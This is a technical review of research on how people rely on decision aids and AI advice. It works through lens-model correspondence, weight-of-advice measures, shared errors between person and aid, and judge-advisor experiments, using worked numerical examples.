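A person and an aid may agree because both are using the same faulty data, so their agreement is not always an independent second opinion, though people sometimes treat it as one. If the radar shows two aircraft 6 miles apart when they are really 4 miles apart, a controller and an algorithm that both rely on the radar will both underestimate the danger.

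Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013), in *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, used another simplified air traffic task. The 32 participants estimated the probability that two aircraft would come into horizontal conflict, using noisy sensor data that the automation also used. The displays differed in whether they added information about the automation's strategy, variability in the task environment, or both.

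Variability matters because the same prediction can imply very different risks. Suppose aircraft have to stay 5 miles apart and two of them are predicted to pass 6 miles apart. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a mile, the chance of a conflict is about 2 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3 miles, it is about 37 per cent. An algorithm that ignores this variability will give the same answer in both cases, and a person who sees only that answer can't tell which case is less certain.

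Participants first judged without any information from the automation, and achievement improved significantly for all of them once they had its judgments. Those who also saw information about the variability of the cues had significantly higher aided achievement than those who saw only the automation's estimate of the probability. The difference between the groups is more informative than the improvement over time, because practice could account for part of the improvement but should benefit both groups equally.

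The result also suggests that people may need information about the world as much as information about the aid. In the experiment on human-automated judge learning, showing the automation's strategy changed how people interacted with it, but that does not mean it made them more accurate. A strategy display shows a controller how the algorithm treats a reading, while a variability display shows how far to trust the reading itself. However, Bass and colleagues had only 32 people spread over several displays and could have missed a modest benefit from one kind of information, so their experiment is a weak basis for ranking the two.

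Noisy data can also make errors shared by the person and the aid look like reliance. If a researcher analyses the judgments using the aircraft's true positions as the cues, the remainders of both the person's judgments and the aid's estimates will contain the sensor errors. The remainders will then correlate, and *C* will be positive even if the person never looked at the aid. The researcher should instead use the readings that the person and the aid had.

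### Conflict and compromise with AI

Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) use Bass and Pritchett's terms for AI in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, which proposes a theory of "reasonable disagreements", in which a person and an AI both have grounds for their conclusions. When people think of the AI as an advanced tool, they treat disagreement as a technical matter. The person and the AI may be using different methods, or the same method with different settings, as when a person and a phishing filter give different weights to spelling mistakes. The lens model can identify the second kind of difference, and Matthews and colleagues suggest showing people how each party weights the cues so that they can resolve the disagreement rationally. They note that in older research on automation, operators commonly resolved conflict by ignoring the system and relying on their own judgment. Operators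 who do this lose the benefit of whatever the system does better and any chance to learn how to work with it.

Their own experiments used a security task in which participants judged whether a human figure was a threat. Participants could see some cues themselves, and a human or AI partner reported others from sensors, such as physiological signs of aggression. The researchers set the true probability of a threat for each set of cues and trained participants beforehand on how strongly each cue indicated a threat. Participants used both kinds of cue fairly rationally, but gave some of the partner's cues, including aggression, less weight than the equivalent visible cues.

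The partner supplies single cues instead of an overall verdict, so this design can measure the influence of each cue separately. If a visible sign of aggression raises someone's estimate of the threat by 20 points, and an equally diagnostic sign reported by the partner raises it by 12, the person has discounted the report by 40 per cent. This discount could reflect distrust of AI or a general preference for what people can see themselves. Comparing the AI partner with the human one would separate these explanations, since the general preference should lower the weight of both partners' reports.

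Matthews and colleagues expect a different kind of conflict when people think of the AI as a humanlike teammate. The person and the AI may then have competing stories about what is happening or who is in charge of the team. They acknowledge that the theory is preliminary, because few people have yet worked with systems that could have such disputes. In one of their examples of reasoning through stories, a parole board has to imagine whether a prisoner's life after release will include a job and a supportive family or drug dealers whom the prisoner met in prison. If an AI gave the board a different story, researchers could still count how often the two reached the same verdict. To trace a disagreement to cue weights, however, they would first have to turn both stories into a common list of cues.

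## Why people can match a good aid more and still be harmed by a poor one

A simple model with made-up figures shows how an operator can rely less on a poor aid than on a good one and still do worse with the poor aid than alone.

Suppose an operator forms a judgment *s* and then averages it with the aid's estimate *a*, giving the aid a weight of *w*:

*h* = *w* · *a* + (1 − *w*) · *s*

As in the hybrid lens model, *w* represents the operator's reliance, and here it is 1 for someone who copies the aid. (The weight of advice applies the same idea to single revisions.) To make the weights comparable, let *s*, *a* and the criterion *y* each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between *s* and *a*, the variance of the aided judgments is

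*V* = *w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ

and the two measures are

correspondence = (*w* + (1 − *w*)ρ) / √*V*

achievement = (*w* · *r*(*a*, *y*) + (1 − *w*) · *r*(*s*, *y*)) / √*V*

where *r*(*a*, *y*) is the aid's quality and *r*(*s*, *y*) is the operator's unaided achievement.

Suppose unaided achievement is 0.60. This is realistic, since in tasks reviewed by Kaufmann and colleagues, bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies reached 0.51, and executives and sales staff predicting *Time* magazine's advertising sales reached 0.75. The good aid has a quality of 0.90 and the poor aid 0.20. Assume the operator's errors are unrelated to either aid's, so ρ is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for the good aid and 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for the poor one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar assumption, that the two judgments are independent once the truth is known,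 as standard in this research but idealised.

Finally, suppose the operator gives the good aid a weight of 0.6 and the poor aid a weight of 0.4.

| | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid quality | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Correspondence if the operator ignores the aid | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Achievement if the operator ignores the aid | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weight the operator gives the aid | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correspondence at that weight | 0.92 | 0.62 |
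| Achievement at that weight | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Best weight | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Correspondence at the best weight | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Achievement at the best weight | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The operator matches the good aid more closely than the poor one. But with the poor aid, the operator's achievement is 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.60 they would have had alone.

### The best weight and the break-even weight

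The operator was right to give the poor aid less weight. At a weight of 0.6, achievement with the poor aid would have been only 0.47. But the weight should have fallen much further. The weight that gives the highest achievement is

best weight = (*r*(*a*, *y*) − ρ · *r*(*s*, *y*)) / ((1 − ρ) · (*r*(*a*, *y*) + *r*(*s*, *y*)))

As the operator gives the poor aid more weight, achievement rises from 0.60 to a peak of 0.61 at a weight of 0.18, returns to 0.60 at about 0.32, and falls to 0.20 for an operator who copies the aid. The operator's weight of 0.4 is above the break-even weight of 0.32, so this operator does worse than one working alone. The good aid has no break-even weight, because even an operator who copies it does better than one who works alone.

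The harm from giving an aid the wrong weight depends on whether the weight is too high or too low and on how good the aid is. Ignoring the poor aid completely would lower the operator's performance by about 0.01 compared with the best weight, while copying it would lower performance by 0.41. Ignoring the good aid would lower performance by 0.31, and copying it by 0.01.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found the same asymmetry for aids that give only an alarm or no alarm. Too much trust in a weak aid can push performance below the unaided level, while too little trust in it does hardly any damage. In the experiments they reviewed, people usually adjusted their behaviour to the quality of the aid, but by less than they should have. In a simulated production task, some participants kept responding to warnings unrelated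 to the state of the system. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people tend to give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to valid ones. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the example follow this pattern, since the best weights are 0.83 and 0.18.

An aid with a quality of 0.20 can still help because its errors are different from the operator's, so some of them cancel out in the average. The operator doesn't need to know which estimates are wrong. Averaging does not work for verdicts that a person has to accept or reject, as with the operator who rejected identifications at random. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes that people in that position would do better to routinely accept or routinely ignore the advice.

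### What accuracy fell from

In the example, the operator's achievement falls from 0.88 with the good aid to 0.58 with the poor one. An ideal user's achievement would also fall, from 0.91 to 0.61, so nearly all of the difference comes from the information in the aids. The harm from the poor aid is the 0.02 by which the operator's achievement falls below the unaided level of 0.60.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* that AI assistance changes a person's expected loss by the difference between two quantities. One is the value of the AI's information to someone who already has the person's information and uses both perfectly. The other is a penalty for using it imperfectly. The AI does harm when the penalty is larger.

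Their result covers squared error, among other losses. If the judgments are on the best scale for predicting the criterion, the squared error as a share of the criterion's variance is 1 minus the square of achievement. For the operator working alone, it is 0.64.

| Change in squared error | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction with perfect use | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for the wrong weight | 0.05 | 0.04 |
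| Net result | 0.42 lower | 0.02 higher |

The operator uses the two aids about equally badly. This mistake hardly matters with the good aid, because its benefit is large, but a mistake of the same size cancels the small benefit of the poor aid. A poor aid can therefore harm people even if they are not especially credulous about poor aids.

With the good aid, the operator does worse than the aid would alone (0.88 versus 0.90). To beat the aid, the operator would have to give it a weight of more than 0.69. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the same contrast in research on people and AI. People with AI generally outperformed people alone, but when the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Depending on the baseline, a study of such a pair could truthfully report that AI assistance improved accuracy or that human involvement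 reduced it.

The model assumes that the operator's own judgment is equally good with any aid, but people may put less effort into it when the aid is good, which can lower accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Meyer and Kuchar describe an older experiment in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

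Suppose an operator with the good aid becomes careless in this way, so that their own judgments achieve only 0.30. In the model, their aided achievement is 0.82 at a weight of 0.6. A careful operator who gives the same weight to a poorer aid, with a quality of 0.80, does slightly better, achieving 0.83.

### Correspondence without influence

The operator's correspondence is 0.92 with the good aid and 0.62 with the poor one, against baselines of 0.54 and 0.12 without any reliance.

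The baseline still affects correspondence once the operator uses the aids. If the operator gave both aids a weight of 0.6, correspondence would be 0.92 with the good aid and 0.85 with the poor one. A researcher who treated correspondence as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude that the operator relied more on the good aid.

Subtracting the baseline as a correction also gives the wrong answer. In the original example, correspondence rises by 0.38 with the good aid and by 0.50 with the poor aid, which suggests that the operator relied more on the poor aid, although they gave it less weight. This happens because the operator's own judgments were already similar to the good aid's estimates, so moving toward those estimates changed the correlation less. If the operator gave both aids a weight of 0.4, correspondence would rise by 0.28 with the good aid and by 0.50 with the poor one.

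A high correspondence can be a warning sign if the aid is known to be poor. At the break-even weight, the operator's correspondence with the poor aid is 0.52, so a higher correspondence means the aid is doing harm. That threshold holds only for these values of unaided achievement, aid quality and ρ, and a researcher would have to measure all three to calculate it.

### When the person and the aid make the same errors

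So far the operator and the aid have made unrelated errors. Suppose instead that each achieves 0.60 alone but their judgments correlate at 0.90, far above the 0.36 that their accuracy alone would produce. Correspondence is then 0.90 even if the operator never looks at the aid. Relying on the aid would help little, because the best possible average of the two has an achievement of only 0.62, compared with 0.73 if their errors were unrelated.

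Robin Hogarth's formula for the accuracy of an average of several experts also gives 0.62. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) discusses this formula and gives another, from Clemen and Winkler, for the number of independent experts that a group of correlated ones is worth. By the second formula, two experts who correlate at 0.90 are worth about 1.05 independent experts.

Broomell and Budescu wanted to explain why experts agree when none of them influences the others. In their model, each expert adds up weighted cues, with some random error. Agreement increases when the experts use similar weights and when the cues correlate with one another, and it decreases when the experts are unreliable. They found that correlation between the cues was central, since it can lead even experts who weight the cues differently to agree.

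Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. For 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* who forecast advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Kaufmann and colleagues list an achievement of 0.75 for such forecasts, which by itself would produce a correlation of about 0.56 between forecasters, so the *Time* staff may have shared few errors. Shared error has to be measured for each task.

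The correlation between people's errors and those of language models also varies by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of human forecasters with those of the older OpenAI models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and at 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Adding the AI forecasts to recalibrated human ones brought no measurable improvement on ForecastBench but reduced squared error by about 3 per cent on the survey experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered both correlations, but only the survey-experiment correlation became negative.

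Some of the 0.96 may reflect caution. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question will make the same error each time, so their errors will correlate perfectly even though neither knows anything. The lack of improvement on ForecastBench is more direct evidence that the AI had little to add. However, Byun and Wilder tested a cautious way of combining forecasts, meant to be safe for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. Someone with a record of the AI's past accuracy might gain more from the AI.

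Their theory explains why shared errors are a particular problem for people who are unsure about an aid. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, a person who knows the aid's minimum quality can safely give it a small enough weight. In the worked example, an operator who knew only that the quality was at least 0.20 could use a weight of 0.18, and achievement would be 0.61 with the poor aid and 0.70 with the good one. If the errors are positively correlated, there may be no safe weight. An aid with a quality of 0.50 whose estimates correlate at 0.90 with the operator's judgments would lower achievement at any positive weight. The operator would do better with the aid whose quality is 0.20 but whose errors are unrelated to the operator's own.

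### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misread agreement that comes from shared evidence. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent even though it rests partly on information the person already has. Suppose an operator averages six radar readings and an aid averages three, all equally reliable. If the aid's three readings are new, combining all nine reduces the variance of the operator's error by a third. If they are three of the operator's six, an operator who treats the aid's answer as new evidence counts them twice, and the variance increases by 11 per cent.

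In Amin and colleagues' model, people who ignore how much of the aid's information they already have will benefit from any aid if they have less than half of it. If they have more than half, a weak aid makes their judgments worse and only a sufficiently informative one helps. A person who allowed for this overlap correctly would never do worse with the aid. The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the aid are and misjudge only the overlap, so it isolates one cause of harm and does not estimate how common harm is.

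Their medical example shows how much it can matter whether two sources are independent. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5 per cent. If both do so independently, it is 83 per cent. But if the AI always flags the same patients as the doctor, their agreement may feel reassuring even though the chance remains 6.5 per cent.

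Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Normative or Confirmative*, tested whether people seek out aids that repeat what they already know. In the study, 456 participants saw a number that indicated how ill each simulated patient was and decided whether the patient needed treatment. Before some blocks of 40 patients, they could spend points on an aid that showed a red or green rectangle. The researchers varied the aid's quality, and they varied the correlation between its underlying reading and the participant's number from 0 to 1.

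Most people avoided redundant aids. The odds of buying a fully redundant aid were about a fifth of the odds of buying an independent one. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Confirmative or Normative?*, Mulugeta, Ben Yaakov and Meyer also found a preference for independent aids. But some participants in the newer experiment paid for an aid that only repeated their own number as a colour. Ben Yaakov and colleagues suggest that the colour may have been easier to interpret than the number, or that people like to gather information even when it is worthless.

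Redundancy also reduced the benefit of the aid. The researchers measured performance by *d*′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart and increases as they get better at it. Average *d*′ was 1.83 in blocks with the aid and 1.53 in blocks where participants had declined it. The researchers' fitted model implies that full redundancy lowered *d*′ by about 0.7 with the best aid and 0.2 with the worst. A redundant aid's mistakes were also harder to notice, because they tended to occur when the participant's own number was misleading too.

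Participants rated the better aids highest when those aids were independent, but they rated the worst aid highest when it was fully redundant (3.9 out of 10, compared with 3.5 when it was independent). They may have taken its consistency with their own number as a sign of quality. But the comparison between aids is uncertain at full redundancy. According to the published procedure, a fully redundant aid used exactly the participant's number, so it should have been equally accurate in all three quality conditions.

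### Measuring unaided judgments as well

Shared accuracy and shared errors both make correspondence a poor measure of reliance on its own. Lens-model researchers can reply that they need not use it on its own, because they can collect unaided judgments too. In the worked model, three correlations are then enough to recover the weight:

*w* = (*r*(*h*, *a*) − ρ · *r*(*h*, *s*)) / ((1 − ρ) · (*r*(*h*, *a*) + *r*(*h*, *s*)))

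This is the formula for the best weight with the aided judgment *h* in place of the criterion. For the good aid, the aided judgments correlate 0.92 with the aid and 0.82 with the unaided judgments, and the formula gives a weight of 0.6. For the poor aid, the correlations are 0.62 and 0.85, and the weight is 0.4. A researcher who also knows the criterion can compare these weights with the best ones.

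The unaided judgment has an advantage over the separate cues in the hybrid lens model because it already reflects what the operator knows but the researcher has not recorded. It also works when the aid is an exact linear function of the cues, as long as the operator's unaided judgments are not identical to the aid's estimates.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", which collects the human and AI judgments independently because people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. The procedure is meant to improve decisions, but its ordinary use would also supply the necessary data by recording how similar the two judgments are before either has influenced the other.

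The estimated weight on the aid is more sensitive to sampling error when the person and the aid share most of their errors. Suppose the person's unaided judgments and the aid's each correlate at 0.60 with the outcome, and the aided judgment weights them equally. If sampling error raises the aided judgment's correlation with the aid by 0.01 and lowers its correlation with the unaided judgment by the same amount, the estimated weight on the aid rises from 0.50 to 0.51 when the errors of the person and the aid are unrelated. It rises to 0.60 when the unaided judgments and the aid's correlate at 0.90.

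Another difficulty is that people do not judge the same case the same way twice. Suppose an operator's first and second judgments correlate at 0.78, the average that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for professionals, and the operator ignores the aid entirely. The second judgments are just as accurate as the first, so they also correlate at 0.54 with the good aid. The formula gives a weight of 0.20 for the good aid and 0.03 for the poor one, so an operator who relied on neither would seem to rely more on the good one. A control group that judges every case twice without advice would again correct for this.

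## Measuring how far people move toward the aid

Researchers who study advice-taking define reliance as a change in judgment that the advice causes, so an operator who agreed with the aid before seeing its estimate does not count as relying on it. Researchers can also measure this change for a single aircraft, whereas they need many aircraft to calculate a correlation.

### The judge-advisor design

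According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, the predominant design for experiments on advice is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A judge makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate and then makes a final one. The questions usually have numerical answers, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities, so that researchers can express the influence of the advice as a percentage.

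In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the advisor was an AI. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. Before answering again, they had to select the features that the AI had highlighted, which showed that they had read the explanation. People using an aid at work may skip the explanation, so it could influence them differently.

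The usual measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the operator first says 50, the aid says 80 and the operator's final answer is 62, the operator has moved 12 of the 30 points toward the aid, so the weight is 12/30, or 0.4. The weight is 0 for someone who keeps their first answer, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to the aid's answer and 1 for someone who copies the aid. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. Whether someone moved too far depends on the best weight for that person and aid.

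Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people. They report that people usually move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward another person's advice, although averaging the two estimates would generally be more accurate. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction.

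The advice was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI".

### Problems with the ratio

If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight of advice is zero divided by zero, and researchers have to drop the case. But advice that confirms a person's opinion can still affect them. In the photograph experiment, participants who received the algorithm's advice raised their confidence from 71 to 80 out of 100 on average. An operator who becomes more confident might act sooner, but the weight of advice would not show the change in confidence.

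The ratio is also unstable when the two estimates are close. Suppose the operator's initial estimate is 78 and the aid's is 80. A final answer of 81 gives a weight of 1.5, and a final answer of 75 gives −1.5, although the operator moved only three points in each case.

Researchers handle such values in different ways. Logg and colleagues set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, discarded weights above 2 or below −1. However, their published formula uses the absolute values of both differences, so it cannot produce a negative weight. Taken literally, it would give an operator who moved from 50 to 40 after advice of 60 a weight of 1, the same as an operator who adopted the advice.

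Truncating the weights to the range from 0 to 1 can make people appear to rely on an aid they ignore. For example, an operator who ignores the aid might give second answers that drift five points up or down from the first at random. If the advice is always 10 points from the first answer, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, and they correctly average 0. After truncation they are 0.5 and 0, and average 0.25. If the advice is always 50 points away, the truncated average is only 0.05. The operator therefore seems to rely more on advice that is close to their own opinion. A good aid's estimates will usually be closer to a competent operator's than a poor aid's will, so truncation alone could make the operator seem to rely more on the good aid.

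Researchers can instead estimate one weight from all the cases, for example by regressing people's revisions on the gaps between the advice and their first estimates. Cases with large gaps then count for more, and this avoids dividing by tiny numbers. The two methods can give considerably different results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, reports a pooled weight of 0.55 on advice from a "personal AI". The average weight of advice was 0.41, once gaps of less than five units were excluded and the rest truncated. A pooled analysis can also handle two advisors at once. When participants saw forecasts from both a personal AI and an "enterprise AI", the weights in their final forecasts were 0.28 on the first, 0.37 on the second and 0.35 on their own initial forecast.

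### What an average weight conceals

An average weight of 0.4 might mean that everyone moved 40 per cent of the way toward the advice, or that 40 per cent of people copied it and the rest ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, show that weights in real data form three clusters, one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. In their two-step model, a person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move.

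In a reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data, people were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, but those who compromised did not move further toward the algorithm's advice. The average weights, 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for a person, had suggested that people in general gave the algorithm somewhat more weight.

Many people do not change their answers at all after seeing advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports separately how many participants changed their answers and how far those people moved. Across its tasks, 34.0 to 54.5 per cent of participants changed their answers after AI advice. This distinction matters for design because a clearer display might help people who consider the advice but misjudge how much to use it, without helping those who never consider it.

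Some researchers make the problem worse by removing the participants with the most extreme behavior. Bogert and colleagues excluded 14 participants from their first experiment because they had always copied the advice or always ignored it, although these are the clearest cases of full reliance and no reliance.

### Choices between options

When the answer is a verdict, there is no distance to divide. Researchers then usually report two fractions:

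agreement fraction = final answers that match the aid / all final answers

switch fraction = changes to the aid's answer / cases where the first answer differed from the aid's

Suppose two operators each judge 20 contacts. The first initially agrees with the aid on 14 and switches to its answer on three of the other six. The second initially agrees on 17 and never switches. Both have an agreement fraction of 85 per cent, but their switch fractions are 50 per cent and zero. The switch fraction is better evidence of influence because it excludes cases where the operator already agreed with the aid before seeing its advice.

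In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) calculated both fractions for 249 people who answered logic questions with four options, helped by an AI that was right on 66.7 per cent of them. The average agreement fraction was 0.665 and the average switch fraction was 0.453. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI shared, these averages imply that people's initial answers matched the AI's on about 39 per cent of the questions, which is more than half of the final agreement. The agreement fraction is almost the same as the AI's accuracy, but this does not show that reliance was calibrated, because participants were right only 56.9 per cent of the time and would have done better by always following the AI.

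The groups also differed more in switch fraction than in agreement fraction. In the first set of questions, people who overestimated their own performance had a switch fraction of 0.32, compared with 0.53 for those who judged it accurately. Their agreement fractions were 0.59 and 0.69.

Even so, some people switch only because they reconsider when asked twice. With two options, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the aid must switch to the aid's answer. With four options, a person who picks a new answer at random will match the aid only a third of the time, so a high switch fraction is stronger evidence of reliance.

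Comparing switch fractions between aids of different quality is harder still, because a better aid is right in more of its disagreements with the operator. If an operator is right about 70 per cent of contacts and makes errors unrelated to the aid's, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time will be correct in 79 per cent of their disagreements, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time will be correct in 39 per cent. Suppose the operator feels less sure when wrong, and so switches in 60 per cent of disagreements where their first answer was wrong and 30 per cent where it was right. The switch fraction will then be 54 per cent with the better aid and 42 per cent with the worse one, even if the operator does not know which aid is better.

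*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both the switch fraction and the weight of advice as descriptions of what people do. Neither measure distinguishes useful changes from harmful ones. Doing that requires scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### Weight of advice and the quality of the advice

Bogert and colleagues tested whether people give less weight to worse advice. Across three experiments, 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. Participants believed the advice came from either an algorithm or the average of 5,000 people's guesses. The advice was always correct in the first two experiments. In the first experiment, participants gave it about 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones.

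In the third experiment, the advice was correct for half the pictures and twice the true number for the other half. People gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than the doubled advice when they thought it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Nobody told them which advice was wrong, so they presumably noticed that some of the numbers were implausible. If the variables were coded as Bogert and colleagues describe, the estimated interaction with difficulty, −0.146, would roughly cancel this difference on hard pictures. That is plausible, since it is easier to reject an estimate of 60 for a picture of 30 people than one of 6,000 for a picture of 3,000. People would then have been least able to discount bad advice on the hard pictures, where they relied on advice most.

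Bad advice can still do harm when people give it less weight, as in the earlier model of a poor aid. Suppose a picture shows 100 people and someone first guesses 90. If they give correct advice a weight of 0.50, their final answer is 95. If they give advice of 200 a weight of 0.39, their final answer is 133, and their error grows from 10 to 33.

The same example shows why the weights for good and bad advice are hard to compare. Someone who moved from 90 to 100 in both cases would have a weight of 1 with the correct advice and 0.09 with the bad advice. In this experiment the bad advice was often further from people's first guesses, and distance itself affects weight. Himmelstein and Budescu describe an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals and gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

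*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) avoided this problem by keeping the relative distance constant. Its 410 participants estimated the value of a house, then saw an estimate that was always 6 per cent below their own. It came from either a valuation algorithm or an estate agent. Some participants also read that 90 per cent of the advisor's assessments were accurate to within $5,000. Half of the participants were deciding whether to sell the house, and the others were reporting its value on a loan application.

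| Advisor and purpose | Weight without an accuracy rate | Weight with the 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, deciding whether to sell | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The accuracy rate increased reliance on the algorithm for people deciding whether to sell, but not for those filling in a loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify a figure to others pay more attention to the fact that the algorithm is sometimes wrong. However, the evidence that people's purpose affected how much weight they gave the algorithm is weak (one-sided *p* = 0.06).

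The experiment varied what people believed about the advice, not how good it was. The advice was based on each person's own estimate, so someone who valued the house at $300,000 received advice of $282,000, while someone who valued the same house at $400,000 received advice of $376,000. The experiment also didn't compare a high accuracy rate with a low one. A pilot study compared rates of 90 and 99 per cent and found no significant difference in the weight people gave the advice, although an aid that was 99 per cent accurate would make a tenth as many errors.

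Results from a more complex task are less encouraging. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured how advice shifted people's choices among treatment plans. When an AI wrongly recommended avoiding a high-quality plan, the share of choices going to the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. Such shifts did not differ significantly in size between good and poor advice, but with only six cases, three of each kind, a moderate difference would have been easy to miss.

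### Does answering first change the judgment?

The main objection to the judge-advisor design is that giving a first answer may alter the reliance that researchers want to measure. Having to answer makes people think about the case, and they may then want to defend what they said. Many real aids show their estimate at the start. In Catalonia, officials use RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see its assessment before confirming or modifying it, and they disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, but nobody knows how often they would have agreed without seeing it.

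Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, based two experiments on this system. In the first, 150 people in Spain read testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the rating that the testimony supported in the first two cases and the opposite rating in the third. One group judged each case before confirming or modifying the AI's assessment. The other group confirmed or modified the assessment first, then gave their own judgment when it was no longer on the screen.

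When the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave an accurate judgment, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen its assessment. When the AI was right, 35.1 per cent of those who judged first were accurate in both cases, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who judged afterwards. The AI's assessment clearly influenced people's judgments, whether it was right or wrong.

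But these figures compare judgments made before and after exposure to the AI, so they do not test the objection. Testing it requires comparing the two groups' answers at the step where they confirmed or modified the assessment. When the AI was wrong, 43.2 per cent of those who had judged first were accurate at this step, against 34.2 per cent of those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −7 to 25 percentage points, so a sizeable benefit is possible. In the second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first were accurate in all three cases where the AI was wrong, against 29.5 per cent of those who had not.

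Answering first therefore made little detectable difference to how people used this AI, though other experiments suggest that it can. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing incorrect AI advice were more accurate and followed it less often. In tasks like that one, a judge-advisor experiment would underestimate how much people rely on an aid when they see its advice before answering.

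The first experiment also shows that counting matching answers can miss much of the AI's influence. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right about the third case before they saw the AI's incorrect assessment and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 gave the AI's answer in the end. The remaining 32 chose "medium", a compromise that counts as neither agreement nor a switch.

### Measuring influence without a first answer

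If answering first is a concern, researchers can randomly assign some people to judge without the aid and others to judge with it. The unaided group then shows what the aided group would have said on average. The second experiment by Agudo and colleagues allows this kind of comparison, because participants gave their own judgments of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. Counting the AI's "low" as 0 and its "high" as 100 gives a weight of advice for the whole group:

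| Testimony and AI assessment | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI | Group weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, AI correct | 18.9 | 16.9 | 0.11 |
| Guilty, AI correct | 77.8 | 81.3 | 0.16 |
| Innocent, AI incorrect | 18.1 | 28.2 | 0.12 |
| Guilty, AI incorrect | 79.8 | 70.8 | 0.11 |

Agudo and colleagues found significant differences only when the AI was incorrect, and concluded that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem. Another possible explanation, based on the weights, is that people gave correct and incorrect assessments about the same weight, but correct ones had less effect because people's judgments were already close to them. The weights for correct assessments are too imprecise to be sure of this.

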